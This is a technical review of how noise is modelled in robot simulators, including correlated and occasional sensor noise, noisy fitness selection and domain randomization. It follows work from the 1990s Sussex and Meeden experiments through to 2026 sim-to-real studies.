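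Position errors may or may not accumulate, depending on how the simulator applies them. If it shifts the robot along one axis by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 mm at every step and leaves it there, the robot will typically be 14 mm off course along that axis after 200 steps. If it uses the shifted position only to calculate that step's readings, the error does not carry over to the next step.

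The distribution of the noise matters too. A uniform error is equally likely to fall anywhere between two limits, which lie 1.73 standard deviations from zero. A bell-shaped error with the same standard deviation exceeds those limits about 8% of the time. This difference could have determined whether noise helped the Sussex light seeker, which needed random errors to lift its sensors over a threshold. If the threshold was two standard deviations away, bell-shaped noise would sometimes reach it, but uniform noise never would.

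Real errors need not be symmetrical either. To illustrate the usual method, Meeden describes a light sensor with an average reading of 66 and a range of 61 to 75, which a programmer might simulate as 66 plus or minus 5. The real readings go up to 9 units above the average, so the simulated sensor would never produce those above 71.

A stated noise percentage can be ambiguous. Floreano gives the typical level in the literature as 5% of the signal, so weak readings get small errors. Other simulators use 5% of the sensor's maximum. The two rules give nearly the same limits for a strong reading of 1,000 (50 and 51 units), but for a distant wall that reads 50, the limits are 2.5 and 51 units, a twentyfold difference.

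### Conservative noise

Miglino and colleagues claim in the abstract of their 1995 paper that a "conservative" form of noise may significantly reduce the performance gap between simulation and reality. They also recommend using sampled sensor readings and running a few final generations of evolution on the robot.

The abstract does not define "conservative" or include any performance figures. The word "form" suggests a kind of noise and not just an amount, but the noise could have entered through the sensors, the motors or the robot's position, and it may or may not have lasted from step to step. The advice to continue evolution on the robot also limits the claim, because it would be unnecessary if the noise always closed the gap.

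Two slides in Floreano's tutorial cite the paper, and each compares obstacle avoidance in simulation and on the real robot. On one, he describes the simplest and most common method, which adds uniform, zero-centred noise to exact values from a formula. He says this does not guarantee perfect transfer because noise in the environment is not uniform. On the other slide, he claims excellent transfer for sampled readings with 5% noise.

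The noise level was about 5% on both slides, so it probably does not explain the better transfer. The sensor model also changed, from an ideal formula to a table of recorded readings. The table includes differences between individual sensors that the formula leaves out, and this alone could explain the improvement. Testing Floreano's explanation, that real noise is not uniform, would require changing only the noise while keeping either the table or the formula.

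His phrase is also ambiguous. "Not uniform" may mean that the errors follow some other distribution, such as a bell curve, or that the noise is stronger in some places than in others. A programmer could change the distribution with one line of code, but modelling noise that varies from place to place would require measurements in many positions.

Summarising the Khepera experiment in their survey, Meyer and colleagues report that the controllers were efficient on the real robot but do not mention the noise.

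Later researchers kept the word but gave it their own meaning. In *Evolutionary online behaviour learning and adaptation in real robots*, Silva, Correia and Christensen cite the 1995 paper for "a conservative form of noise" and then describe theirs as a random bell-shaped error within 5% of the sensor's maximum value. They limited motor noise to 5% of the current command. This is ordinary noise of modest size, and the 2017 description is not evidence of what Miglino and colleagues did in 1995.

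Silva, Correia and Christensen also evolved controllers with sampled readings and with perfect sensors, using 30 simulated runs for each of the three sensor models on each of three tasks. They concluded that more accurate simulations may lead to better controllers. Their sampled and noisy models differed in more than the noise, so the experiment, like Floreano's two slides, cannot isolate the effect of the noise.

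### Sensors that err together

Most simulators of the period used independent noise, drawing a separate random error for each sensor at each step. Meeden's 1998 paper challenged the assumption of independence with measurements from real sensors.

She placed two light sensors 2.5 cm apart and recorded both once a second for a minute. To rule out a fluctuating power supply as a common cause, she connected them to separate controller boards with separate batteries. She then calculated the correlation between the two sets of readings, where 100% means that they rise and fall exactly in step and 0% means that they have no straight-line relationship.

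The sensors were more strongly correlated in darker conditions. With a 75-watt bulb about 30 cm away they were 5% correlated, and with the same bulb about 60 cm away they were 85% correlated. The correlation was 76% under the room's fluorescent lights and 98% with the lights off and the shades drawn. In the bulb test, the sensors' readings also covered a wider range when the bulb was further away.

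Meeden also examined the camera and sonar of a larger robot, the Pioneer 1. She pointed the camera at a corner of a room and recorded the blue component of two neighbouring pixels. With the fluorescent lights on, the two values were 37% correlated, and with the lights off they were 14% correlated, the opposite of the trend in the light sensors. The sonar readings, taken about 30 cm from a closed wooden door, hardly varied. When they did, two of the seven sensors were 65% correlated. Meeden suggested that sonar may be less noisy because it measures a signal that it sends out.

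A minute of readings is too short to establish the low correlations. With 60 independent pairs of readings, two unrelated sensors will show a correlation between about −25% and +25% in 95% of cases. Meeden's example of two simulated sensors with independent noise had a correlation of 29%. The correlations of 5% and 14% are therefore no evidence of shared error, but those of 76% and above are far too high to be due to chance.

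Slow changes could still have inflated the correlations. If the lamp dimmed slightly over the minute, both sensors would drift in the same direction and be highly correlated, even if their second-to-second errors were unrelated. Meeden reported how the two sensors varied together, but not how each reading related to the one before it. A simulator needs both, because a slow drift affects a controller very differently from a flicker.

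None of these measurements came from a Khepera, although a change in room lighting could plausibly affect several of its infrared sensors at once. K-Team found that the Khepera II's ambient reading usually stayed stable under a constant test lamp, so the amount of shared noise may depend as much on the room as on the robot.

### Why sharing changes what a controller can rely on

Suppose each of a robot's six front sensors has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 units. The table shows how reliable two simple calculations are when the errors are independent and when every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.85.

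| Calculation | Error if independent | Error if 85% correlated |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all six sensors | 4.1 | 9.4 |
| Difference between two sensors | 14.1 | 5.5 |

Independent errors partly cancel in an average of several readings but add up in the difference between two. A shared error that raises every reading by the same amount also raises the average by that amount, but does not change the differences between readings.

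A simulator with only independent noise can therefore make some strategies seem more reliable than they are and others less reliable. It would favour a controller that stops when the average brightness passes a threshold, but on a robot with shared noise this controller would stop in the wrong place more often than expected. It would also discourage steering by comparing the left and right sensors, which such a robot could do quite accurately. Changing the overall noise level cannot correct both errors.

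Shared noise might even have let the real Sussex light seeker work, since it drove forward only when both of its light sensors crossed a threshold together. If the threshold were two standard deviations away, independent noise at the measured level would make both sensors cross it in about 0.05% of steps. If the sensors shared all their error, both would cross in 2.3% of steps, close to the 2.5% under the doubled noise that the controller evolved with. The real robot still failed, so either its sensors shared little error in that arena or the threshold was too far away for sharing to help.

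### Meeden's noise model

Meeden's model splits the noise into a shared part and an independent part. For sensor n, the simulated reading is

s_n = b_n + D + I_n.

Here b_n is the base reading, which for a light sensor depends on its distance from the lamp. D is a random error shared by a whole group of sensors, and I_n is a further random error for sensor n alone.

At each step, the simulator calculates every sensor's base reading. It averages the base readings within the group and draws D once, uniformly between −d% and +d% of that average. Then it draws a separate I_n for each sensor, between −i% and +i% of that sensor's base reading, and adds D and I_n to the base reading.

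In one of Meeden's examples, two sensors have base readings of 100 and 110, with 8% shared noise and 2% independent noise. The group average is 105, so the shared error D lies between −8.4 and +8.4. The independent errors are at most ±2 for the first sensor and ±2.2 for the second. If D is +5 and the independent errors are −1 and +2, the readings are 104 and 117. At the next step D might be −6, and both readings would fall.

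The correlation follows from the variances. A uniform error with limits of ±d has a variance of d²/3. Since the two sensors have only D in common, their covariance, the part of their variation that they share, is d²/3. The variance of each sensor is d²/3 + i²/3, so the correlation is approximately

d² / (d² + i²).

It is only approximate because the shared error is a percentage of the group's average, each independent error is a percentage of that sensor's own reading, and Meeden's program rounds the errors to whole numbers.

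With 8% shared and 2% independent noise, the formula gives 64/68, or 94%, and Meeden's simulated minute gave 96%. With 2% shared and 8% independent noise, the formula gives 4/68, or 6%, and the simulated minute gave 14%. Chance could produce both differences in 60 readings.

Solving the formula for d/i gives the ratio of shared to independent error that would reproduce each of Meeden's measurements.

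| Real sensors | Conditions | Correlation | Shared error ÷ independent error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two light sensors | Bulb about 30 cm away | 5% | 0.2 |
| Two light sensors | Bulb about 60 cm away | 85% | 2.4 |
| Two light sensors | Fluorescent lights on | 76% | 1.8 |
| Two light sensors | Lights off, shades drawn | 98% | 7.0 |
| Neighbouring camera pixels | Fluorescent lights on | 37% | 0.8 |
| Neighbouring camera pixels | Fluorescent lights off | 14% | 0.4 |
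| Two sonar sensors | Facing a wooden door | 65% | 1.4 |

Moving the bulb from 30 to 60 cm changed the ratio about tenfold, so no single setting would suit a robot that drives towards a lamp. Meeden therefore split the noise roughly equally between the two parts, as a compromise between bright and dark conditions.

None of the simulated sensor errors carry over from one time step to the next. The model draws D afresh at every step, so if some of the measured correlation came from slow drift in the light, that drift would appear in the simulation as rapid flicker.

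### The test on Khepera

Meeden compared the two kinds of noise on a light-sensing task. A Khepera robot had to turn in place to face a lamp. To make this harder, it had to turn by at least a small amount at every step, and every fifth step the experimenter's program changed its heading by a random amount. Because the robot stayed in one spot, errors in simulated driving could not build up.

The controller was a neural network with six light inputs, two units in the middle and two outputs, which set the direction and the power of the turn. The score at each step was

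fitness = balance × intensity × turning.

Khepera's light readings run from 0 in the brightest light to 525 in the dark. Balance is 1 − d/525, where d is the difference between the average readings of the three left and three right sensors. Intensity is 1 − f/525, where f is the average reading of the two front sensors. Turning is 0 if the robot did not turn and 1 if it did.

For example, if the left and right averages differ by 26 and the front sensors average 75, balance is 0.95, intensity is 0.86 and the score is 0.81. A successful controller in one of Meeden's tests averaged 0.818 over its 60 steps.

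She adapted a freely available Khepera simulator and used it to evolve a population of 25 networks for 50 generations. She tested the best network in simulation and then on the real robot. She then bred a new population of ten from that network, evolved it on the robot for five generations, and tested the best network on the robot again. She repeated this process ten times for each kind of noise, at overall noise levels of 5% and 10%.

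At the 5% noise level, one simulator had 5% independent noise and the other had 3% shared and 2% independent noise. The controllers evolved in the two simulators scored almost the same in simulation, but both sets' scores dropped sharply when Meeden moved them to the robot. The controllers evolved with only independent noise lost more, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Further evolution on the robot improved both sets, though not quite to their level in simulation. In the final test, the controllers that started with combined noise averaged 0.795 and those that started with independent noise averaged 0.763, a significant difference (p < 0.05). Front sensors reading 18 units brighter on the scale of 525 would change the score by about as much.

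At the 10% level, the two kinds of noise performed similarly.

| Simulated noise | Shared part | Independent part | Expected correlation | Standard deviation | Final score on the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% combined | 3% | 2% | 69% | 2.1% | 0.795 |
| 10% combined | 5% | 5% | 50% | 4.1% | 0.770 |
| 5% independent | none | 5% | 0% | 2.9% | 0.763 |
| 10% independent | none | 10% | 0% | 5.8% | 0.757 |

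The expected correlations and standard deviations follow from the model's equations, and the standard deviations are percentages of the base reading.

### Kind or amount?

Meeden meant to change only the kind of noise and keep its amount constant, but the standard deviation of the combined noise was about 28% smaller than that of independent noise at the same nominal level. The combined noise added an error of up to 3% to another of up to 2%, so the total could reach 5% only when both were at their limits in the same direction, which rarely happens.

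The difference could matter, since the 5% level gave a better final score than the 10% level in both models. The final scores follow nearly the same order as the standard deviations, with only the two middle rows of the table out of order, by 0.007.

But size alone doesn't explain the result well either. Halving the independent noise, from a standard deviation of 5.8% to 2.9%, improved the final score by only 0.006, so it would be odd if a further cut to 2.1% improved it by 0.032. The kind of noise may well have contributed. A simulator with 4.2% shared and 2.8% independent noise would have tested this directly, because its standard deviation equals that of 5% independent noise.

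How Meeden grouped the sensors could also have changed the result, but she does not describe the grouping for the Khepera test. If all six sensors formed one group, the shared error would almost cancel when the robot compared its left and right sides. In the 5% experiment, the random error in that comparison would have been about 0.9% of the base reading, compared with 2.4% for independent noise. If the left and right sensors formed separate groups, the shared errors would not cancel, and the error would have been 2.6%, slightly more than with independent noise.

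Evolution in simulation reached its best score after an average of 35.0 generations with combined noise and 42.8 with independent noise, a difference significant at the 5% level. This fits the sensors being in a single group, which would make comparisons between left and right more reliable and good controllers easier to find. But a smaller typical error would also make good controllers easier to find, and could explain the faster search even if the sensors were in two groups.

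Meeden's data support a narrower claim than she makes. She states in the abstract that the new model improves the transfer of results from simulation to reality, and in the conclusions that the improvement was significant. She had named two points at which to compare transfer, immediately after the move to the robot and again after further evolution there. With two noise levels, that makes four comparisons, only one of which was significant. If the kind of noise made no difference, four independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time.

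The significant result also came at the later point, after five generations of selection on the real robot had reshaped the controllers, so the score measures how good a starting point the simulation had provided. That is useful to anyone who plans to finish evolution on the robot. It is less relevant to controllers that have to work as soon as they leave the simulator, for which Meeden found no significant advantage.

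The 5% and 10% noise levels and the equal split were assumptions. Meeden measured strong correlations on other hardware but did not report correlations for the Khepera's light sensors, so it is hard to tell whether the combined noise did better because it resembled the robot's noise more closely. The large drop with both kinds of noise also suggests that most of the reality gap in this experiment had some other cause, such as errors in the simulated light.

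### Occasional noise

Noise can also differ in how often it occurs. *Trends in Evolutionary Robotics* (Meeden and Kumar, 1998) describes a 1993 experiment by Meeden, McGraw and Blank in which neural networks trained in simulation always performed better on the real robot than in the simulator, the opposite of the usual reality gap. The suspected cause was that the real robot's readings and movements were noisy only occasionally, while the simulator's were noisy all the time.

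Two sources of noise can differ in this way and still have the same standard deviation. For example, one might add an error with a standard deviation of 10 units at every step, and the other an error with a standard deviation of 50 units in one step out of 25. Both have an overall standard deviation of 10 units, but the second leaves 24 steps out of 25 free of error. A controller that steers by feedback can recover from a rare large error during the error-free steps that follow, while one that depends on a single reading at a critical moment may fail badly.

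Meeden and Kumar thought this result somewhat contradicted the Sussex findings, because extra noise had helped in one case and not in the other. They suggested that doubling the noise might be too drastic, and that a smaller increase above the measured level could help. The two experiments may not conflict, because a robot that does better than its simulated version scores lower on the Sussex correspondence scale.

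The explanation remains a suspicion, because nobody ran the simulator with occasional noise to see whether the advantage disappeared.

### Noise models in recent simulators

Some recent work uses a different noise model for each type of sensor. *Autonomous Embodied Agents* (2025) describes a navigation system trained in simulation and then adapted to LoCoBot, a small wheeled research robot. To make the system more resilient to camera noise, its developers added Gaussian noise to the colour images and used the Redwood noise model for the depth images. If the Gaussian errors are independent from pixel to pixel, as they usually are, they leave out the weak correlation that Meeden measured between neighbouring pixels under fluorescent light.

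LoCoBot also estimates its position by adding up the rotation of its wheels at every step. An error in one step remains in every later estimate, so the position estimate has persistent noise even if the wheel sensors' errors are independent.

The swarm simulations of Leopardi and colleagues include something closer to occasional noise, with ground sensors that are right 85% of the time. If the simulator draws each error independently, a controller that takes the majority of its last five readings will be right about 97% of the time. On a real floor, a stain or a shadow could cause the same wrong reading five times in a row, and the majority would be wrong too.

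## When noise slowed evolution and when it sped it up

The amount and kind of noise affect the search as well as the finished controller. A genetic algorithm chooses parents by their scores in a few trials, and in a noisy simulator those scores are only estimates of how good the controllers are. In 1995 Jakobi and colleagues gave this as a reason why too much noise produces worse behaviour. In 1998 Seth, who evolved controllers for the same robot at the same university, reported in *Noise and the Pursuit of Complexity* that a large amount of noise had made evolution faster.

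### Selection on noisy scores

A controller's true fitness is the average score it would reach over an unlimited number of trials. Suppose controller A has a true fitness of 0.6 and controller B has 0.5, and each controller's single-trial score is normally distributed around its true fitness with standard deviation σ. The average of n trials then has a standard deviation of σ/√n, and the difference between the two controllers' averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n).

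Suppose controller A's true fitness is 0.1 higher than controller B's, and the score from a single trial has standard deviation σ. With two trials each, the difference between their average scores also has standard deviation σ. B then outscores A 16% of the time if σ is 0.1 and 31% of the time if σ is 0.2, compared with 50% if the ranking were random. Giving each controller twelve trials at σ = 0.2 reduces the standard deviation of the difference to 0.082, and B outscores A 11% of the time.

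Luck matters more in a whole population because the algorithm breeds from the top scorers, whose scores are the most likely to be inflated by luck. If 64 controllers, the size of the Sussex population, all had a true fitness of 0.5 and their measured scores were normally distributed, the highest score would on average be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

| Spread of a single trial (σ) | Trials per controller | B outscores A | Typical top score among 64 controllers worth 0.5 |
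|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 | 16% | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 31% | 0.83 |
| 0.2 | 8 | 16% | 0.67 |
| 0.2 | 12 | 11% | 0.64 |

With two trials at σ = 0.2, a controller worth 0.6 would itself need a lucky score to come top of this population.

How far this slows evolution depends on how much the controllers really differ. If their true fitnesses have a standard deviation of s, selecting the top scorers achieves a fraction

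√( s² / (s² + σ²/n) )

of the improvement that error-free scores would give. For s = 0.1 and two trials, the fraction is 82% at σ = 0.1 and 58% at σ = 0.2. Twelve trials at σ = 0.2 raise it to 87%.

Using twelve trials per controller instead of two therefore increases each generation's progress by half, but takes six times as long. Even when the real differences between controllers are tiny, progress per generation can't increase by more than a factor of √6, or about 2.4. By this measure, six generations with two trials per controller should make more progress than one generation with twelve.

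The formula does not cover the end of the run, when the experimenter has to choose one controller and the top scorer was probably lucky. It also assumes that each score counts only once, but in some algorithms a lucky score continues to count for much longer.

Jakobi and colleagues read their behaviour marks as showing which noise level gave the best "value for money", meaning the most robust behaviour for a given number of trials. More trials meant more computing time, and using twelve instead of two would have stretched all thirty runs from about a day of computing to more than six days.

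### Lucky scores that stay

In the Sussex algorithm, each new controller replaced a member of its parents' neighbourhood on the grid, and low scorers were the most likely to be replaced. A controller that scored well in one lucky evaluation could therefore survive and keep breeding for a long time unless the program tested it again.

In work published in 1994, the computer-graphics researcher Craig Reynolds evolved programs to steer a simulated vehicle clear of walls, without using a physical robot. Programs evolved without noise were brittle. His first attempt with noise failed to produce a good program, but a later one succeeded after he had fixed the sensors in place on the vehicle.

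Reynolds made room for new programs by removing existing ones at random. In a population of 100, for example, a program has a 37% chance of surviving 100 replacements and less than a 1% chance of surviving 500. In the long run it can affect the population only through its offspring, which the computer scores in new trials. A program that owed its score to luck tends to have offspring with ordinary scores, and its line dies out. If the computer always removed the lowest scorer instead, the luckiest program could stay until the end of the run.

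Random removal discards good programs as readily as bad ones, so the good ones have to breed before they are removed.

Reynolds's successful noisy attempt also used a different, fixed arrangement of sensors, so the runs do not show that noise made the programs robust. Fixing the sensors narrows the choices open to a program, and that alone might have removed some brittle strategies. Separating the two effects would require runs with fixed sensors and no noise, scored on the same test courses.

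### Seth's homing robots

Seth repeated Floreano and Mondada's homing experiment in simulation. In this experiment, a Khepera robot has to recharge a simulated battery before it runs out. The battery refills when the robot crosses a black patch of floor in one corner, beside a small light. At every step the robot earns points for speed and for staying away from walls, except on the black patch, where it earns nothing. The score does not directly reward recharging, but a robot that recharges runs longer and collects more points.

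He followed Jakobi's minimal-simulation method, using small tables of rough values that the simulator scaled for distance and speed. A genetic algorithm evolved the weights and thresholds of a network with a fixed layout. Each evaluation consisted of twelve trials.

Seth compared high noise with almost none. The high-noise simulator added random error at every step to the infrared, light and floor sensors, the robot's position and heading, and its rate of turning. When the robot hit a wall, the simulator moved it to a random spot nearby and made large random changes to its heading and speed.

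Other quantities changed only between trials: the size of the arena, the radius of the charging area, the angle over which the light sensors responded, and the levels of sensor noise. Jakobi had recommended varying the noise levels between trials but had not tested this. In the low-noise simulator, nothing varied between trials, and the noise within them was very small.

The best robots reached the maximum lifetime in far fewer generations with high noise than with low noise, but the low-noise runs eventually produced robots that were just as fit.

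Seth plotted the lifetime of the fittest robot in each generation. With noise, the fittest robot is partly lucky, so its lifetime tends to overstate its ability. The bias is probably small here because lifetimes were capped. If the plotted lifetimes are averages over an evaluation, a robot could reach the cap only by surviving all twelve trials.

#### Two ways of getting home

Seth then analysed six robots evolved with high noise and six evolved with low noise. In the normal arena their paths looked very similar, and both kinds repeatedly found the charging area. He changed the arena to see how they did it.

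When he removed the black floor, the high-noise robots drove to the corner where it should have been and stayed nearby, apparently searching. When he removed the light, they set off normally but soon began to circle, as if trying to turn towards a lamp. The low-noise robots behaved as before in both cases. They drove in straight lines and turned at walls, which in a predictable arena happened to take them across the charging area often enough.

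Seth also removed the walls, so that the charging area became a full circle around the light, and tested one robot of each kind. The low-noise robot reached the charging area only once. It could not turn without a wall to react to. The high-noise robot did worse than it had in the walled arena, but it reached the charging area much more often than the low-noise robot and sometimes returned to it several times.

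The networks differed in the same way, although their layouts were identical. Seth fed short bursts of activity into one group of inputs at a time and recorded which of the five hidden units (those between the inputs and outputs) responded strongly. The high-noise robots had significantly more hidden units that responded to light and to the battery level. The low-noise robots' hidden units responded almost entirely to the infrared sensors.

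Controllers evolved with high noise worked on real Khepera robots without adjustment, in a makeshift arena with wooden walls and a torch at one corner. The robots followed paths similar to those in simulation, though they very occasionally hit a wall and normally recovered. Controllers evolved with low noise did not transfer effectively. Seth describes these results in words and gives no transfer scores, so the size of the difference is unclear.

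The low-noise strategy was a mild simulator exploit. It depended on a fixed arena size, a fixed charging-area radius and turns that came out the same every time. The high-noise simulator varied the arena and the charging area between trials and added random error to the turns within each trial. This made the straight-line strategy unreliable, so selection favoured robots that used the light.

Seth accepted that a more specific fitness function might have produced light-guided homing in a noise-free simulator, and he did not claim that noise permits behaviour that could not evolve without it.

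### Why noise helped in 1998 and doubled noise disappointed in 1995

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the two experiments compared different noise levels. Seth's low-noise condition resembles the zero-noise condition in the 1995 experiment, and he had no condition with measured noise. Both experiments found that some noise was better than none, since measured noise had the highest average scores in 1995. Evolution in Seth's simulator might still have been slower with high noise than with moderate noise.

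Seth also gave each controller six times as many trials. If doubling the noise moved the spread of the scores from 0.1 to 0.2 in the example above, the 1995 runs would have misranked A and B 31% of the time, while twelve trials would have misranked them 11% of the time. Selection in Seth's runs could therefore tolerate noise that would have overwhelmed it in the Sussex runs of 1995.

Variation between trials may also have mattered. The 1995 simulator randomized only the robot's starting position and heading from trial to trial. Extra error at each step makes a brittle strategy less precise, but a strategy that depends on the size of the arena can still work. That dependence shows up only when the robot is tested over several trials in different arenas.

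The tasks differed too. Jakobi and colleagues described light seeking as having a much smoother fitness landscape than obstacle avoidance. In a fitness landscape, each possible controller is a point whose height is its fitness, and evolution climbs by small mutations. A light seeker can turn at once or follow a slow curve and still reach the light, so small improvements raise its fitness a little, and good light seekers appeared early in the runs. An obstacle avoider crashes unless it turns almost as soon as its short-range sensors detect something.

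Homing probably has an even rougher fitness landscape, because a robot that just misses the charging area runs out of power as early as one that misses it by a lot, while one that touches it gets a full recharge.

Seth speculated informally that noise smooths such a landscape. Suppose a robot's usual path misses the charging area by 4 cm and a mutation reduces the miss to 2 cm. Without noise, neither robot recharges, so the mutation gives no selective advantage. If random error shifts the path sideways with a standard deviation of 2 cm, the 4 cm path touches the area 2% of the time and the 2 cm path 16% of the time. Over twelve trials, the mutation raises the chance of at least one recharge from 24% to 87%. Selection can then favour it even though the robot's usual path still misses the charging area.

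Seth compared noise in a fitness evaluation to the random guessing in a model by Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan. They had simulated a population in which only one exact combination of genes had any advantage. Individuals born close to that combination could find the rest by learning during their lives, which in this model meant guessing at random. Being close therefore became an advantage too, and the single sharp peak in fitness gained slopes.

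He also suggested that noise may remove some peaks altogether. If the straight-line strategy no longer works, evolution can't settle on it and can go directly to light-guided homing. This idea fits the behaviour of his twelve robots well, but it does not explain the difference in speed, because the low-noise runs took longer to find their strategy even though it was simpler.

One possible reason is that small mutations can disrupt the straight-line strategy. If a mutation changes the turn at one wall by 1°, the robot is 0.7 cm off course after another 40 cm, and the error grows with every wall after that. A good robot's offspring could therefore miss the charging area, and would often perform much worse than their parent. A robot that steers by the light corrects such errors as it goes.

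The 1995 behaviour scores offer slight support for smoothing, because doubled noise did somewhat better than zero noise in obstacle avoidance, the rougher task, and somewhat worse in light seeking. With five runs per group, those differences could easily be chance. Rerunning Seth's high-noise simulator with two trials per controller, and again with twelve trials and noise only within trials, would be a more direct test. If the speed-up disappeared with two trials, the number of trials would explain much of the conflict with the 1995 results. If it disappeared when noise was limited to within trials, the variation between trials would be responsible.

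### Measuring how much variation evolution can stand

Experimenters in the 1990s chose their noise levels by measurement, convention or intuition. Carvalho and Nolfi (2022), in *The Role of Morphological Variation in Evolutionary Robotics*, proposed a way to check the noise level while evolution is running. Nolfi helped build the Rome group's sampled simulator in 1994.

Their method is to test the whole population twice and compare the two rankings. If s is the population size and r1 and r2 are a robot's places in the two rankings, the impact of variation is

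IV = average of |r1 − r2| / (s − 1).

Without variation, every robot keeps its rank and IV is 0. If the scores depend only on chance, IV averages about 0.333. Carvalho and Nolfi convert IV to a signal-to-noise ratio, (0.333 − IV) / 0.333, which is 100% when the rankings agree perfectly and about 0% when they are unrelated.

The experiments used five standard simulated walking and hopping machines, from a one-legged hopper to a humanoid, with ten evolutionary runs per setting. They varied the robot's starting posture and added random error to its motor commands at every step.

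With the usual variation in starting posture, the signal-to-noise ratio was 25% for the hopper and 3% for the humanoid. This means that in the hopper's population of 40, a robot typically moved about 10 places between rankings, compared with 13 if the scores had been random. In the humanoid's population of 500, a robot typically moved about 161 places, compared with 167 if the scores had been random.

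The hopper and three of the other machines nevertheless learned to move well, which shows how much misranking evolution can tolerate. The humanoid never learned to walk under these conditions, but it did in most runs when Carvalho and Nolfi cut the variation in its starting posture from 0.1 to 0.03 radians.

Their algorithm was unusually well suited to noise. It tests many slightly altered versions of one network, then moves the network in the direction that tended to score higher, rather than copying a few top scorers. A lucky score is therefore only one of 40 or 500 that determine the move. A 1995 genetic algorithm, in which a lucky controller could breed repeatedly, would probably have failed at a lower level of noise.

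Carvalho and Nolfi also tested whether extra trials help. They gave each robot 1, 2, 3, 5 or 10 trials per evaluation and lengthened the runs in proportion, so that the extra trials did not reduce the number of generations. More trials significantly improved the hopper, the four-legged ant and the humanoid, made no significant difference to the half-cheetah, a two-legged runner, and made the two-legged walker significantly worse.

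The walker result conflicts with the simple misranking argument that a better estimate of fitness can only help. Carvalho and Nolfi suggest that averaging over many trials favours mediocre but reliable strategies over ones that do very well in some trials and badly in others. The Sussex group wanted that preference because it removes hit-or-miss controllers, but it can also remove an unreliable controller whose descendants might have become fast and dependable.

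Robots tolerated errors in the motor commands much better than variation in the starting posture. According to Carvalho and Nolfi, this is probably because motor errors build up slowly and a robot can correct them by its own actions, while a bad starting posture harms performance immediately.

Larger motor noise was sometimes an advantage. One scoring rule gave a bonus for staying upright, and many robots evolved to stand still and collect it. Raising the motor-noise setting from 0.01 to 0.3 made this less common. Under that rule, robots evolved at 0.3 outperformed those evolved at 0.01, even when both faced the smaller noise in the final test. The experiment varied only the noise level, and its result resembles Seth's idea that noise can remove an inferior solution on which evolution would otherwise settle.

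Carvalho and Nolfi recommend reducing the variation or adding trials only when IV is high and the population has also stopped improving. Under this rule, the Sussex group could have tested all 64 controllers twice at each noise level to find out whether doubled noise had obscured their ranking. A second test of the population would have taken 64 more evaluations, about 6% of a 1,000-evaluation run. Carvalho and Nolfi ran all their tests in simulation, so their results can show how variation affects the search but not how well the controllers would transfer.

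### Domain randomization

Most researchers who train robots in simulation now use reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts the weights of a single network, called a policy, by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. Many also vary the simulator's settings at random during training, such as the robot's mass, floor friction or motor delay, which they call domain randomization. This is much the same as the between-trial noise that Jakobi and Seth used.

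*Physical AI* (2026) expresses the aim as maximizing average reward over a distribution of simulator settings, rather than reward in one simulated world. Someone has to choose how wide to make that distribution, which is another form of the 1995 question of how much noise to add.

#### Narrow, tuned and wide ranges

Recent comparisons often find that intermediate ranges work best. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a team trained a walking humanoid with narrow, tuned and wide ranges, and measured how far its forward speed strayed from the commanded speed. The typical error was 0.20 m per second with the tuned ranges, 0.27 with the wide ones and 0.35 with the narrow ones. The team had adjusted the tuned ranges for this balance, so their lower error was expected. The more informative result is that the narrow ranges did more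 harm than the wide ones, which agrees with Meeden's 1998 rule for noise.

Sideways speed and turning hardly changed with the width of the ranges, so the penalty depended on what the team measured.

*Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compared policies trained without randomization and with four increasingly wide ranges of randomization, using three learning algorithms. When the test worlds were centred on the simulator's standard settings, narrow randomization often improved performance, but widening it further could reduce the gain. The best width depended on the task and the algorithm.

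The explanation there is that a wide range makes the problem harder and leaves less experience of any one part of it. The effect grows quickly with the number of settings. If a simulator varies three settings independently and evenly by up to 50% either way, fewer than one episode in a hundred has all three within 10% of their standard values. A robot whose true settings are close to the standard ones would gain little from most of its training.

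#### Slower learning

*GzDRL* (2026) gives figures for both the drawback and the benefit of varying a simulator's settings during training. The task was to balance an upright pendulum on a small four-rotor drone. In one version of the training, the simulator changed the drone's mass, inertia and motor response times every ten episodes, each by up to 10% either way. In the other, these settings stayed fixed.

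The policy trained with randomization earned less reward during training than the one trained without it, an average of 398 against 428, but that gap is small beside the spread of about 130 in each set of rewards. In 1,000 test episodes with randomly varied settings, it earned 643 against 440. The tests were simulated and had the same kind of variation as the randomized training, so they show robustness to changes the policy was trained on. Its performance on a real drone would need a separate test.

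*Multimodal Fusion for Sim2real Transfer in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that large randomization makes training diverge, meaning the policy gets worse instead of settling. Its method waits until the policy's success rate is high enough, then gradually widens the randomization ranges. The added width is proportional to 1 − λ^T, where T counts episodes and λ is slightly below 1. If λ were 0.99, the ranges would reach 63% of their full width after 100 episodes and 95% after 300.

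*Physical AI* describes an automatic version in which each range widens whenever the policy meets a performance target within its current limits. Carvalho and Nolfi found that motor noise that increased over the generations or during a trial did no better than constant noise, though they had expected a similar benefit. Gradual widening may be more useful where full variation from the start would make training fail, which was not the case for the machines in their experiment.

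#### Over-cautious behaviour

Training over a wide range of conditions can also make a policy too cautious, even when it learns successfully. If a simulated floor may be anything from ice to rubber and the robot cannot tell which, the best single policy walks slowly enough for ice even on rubber. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) warns that wide variation can produce this conservatism even on the standard robot, and that tasks needing speed and accuracy suffer most. It recommends measuring the robot's important properties as accurately as is practical, randomizing over the remaining uncertainty, and testing policies both at the standard settings and at settings held back from training.

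*Sim-to-Real Powertrain Vibration Control via Model-Based Assisted Domain-Randomized Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same trade-off in powertrain control. A wider randomization range covers larger model errors, but it makes learning harder and may make the policy more conservative.

The width of each range matters, but the settings also have to make sense together. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that implausible combinations can teach a policy the wrong behavior.

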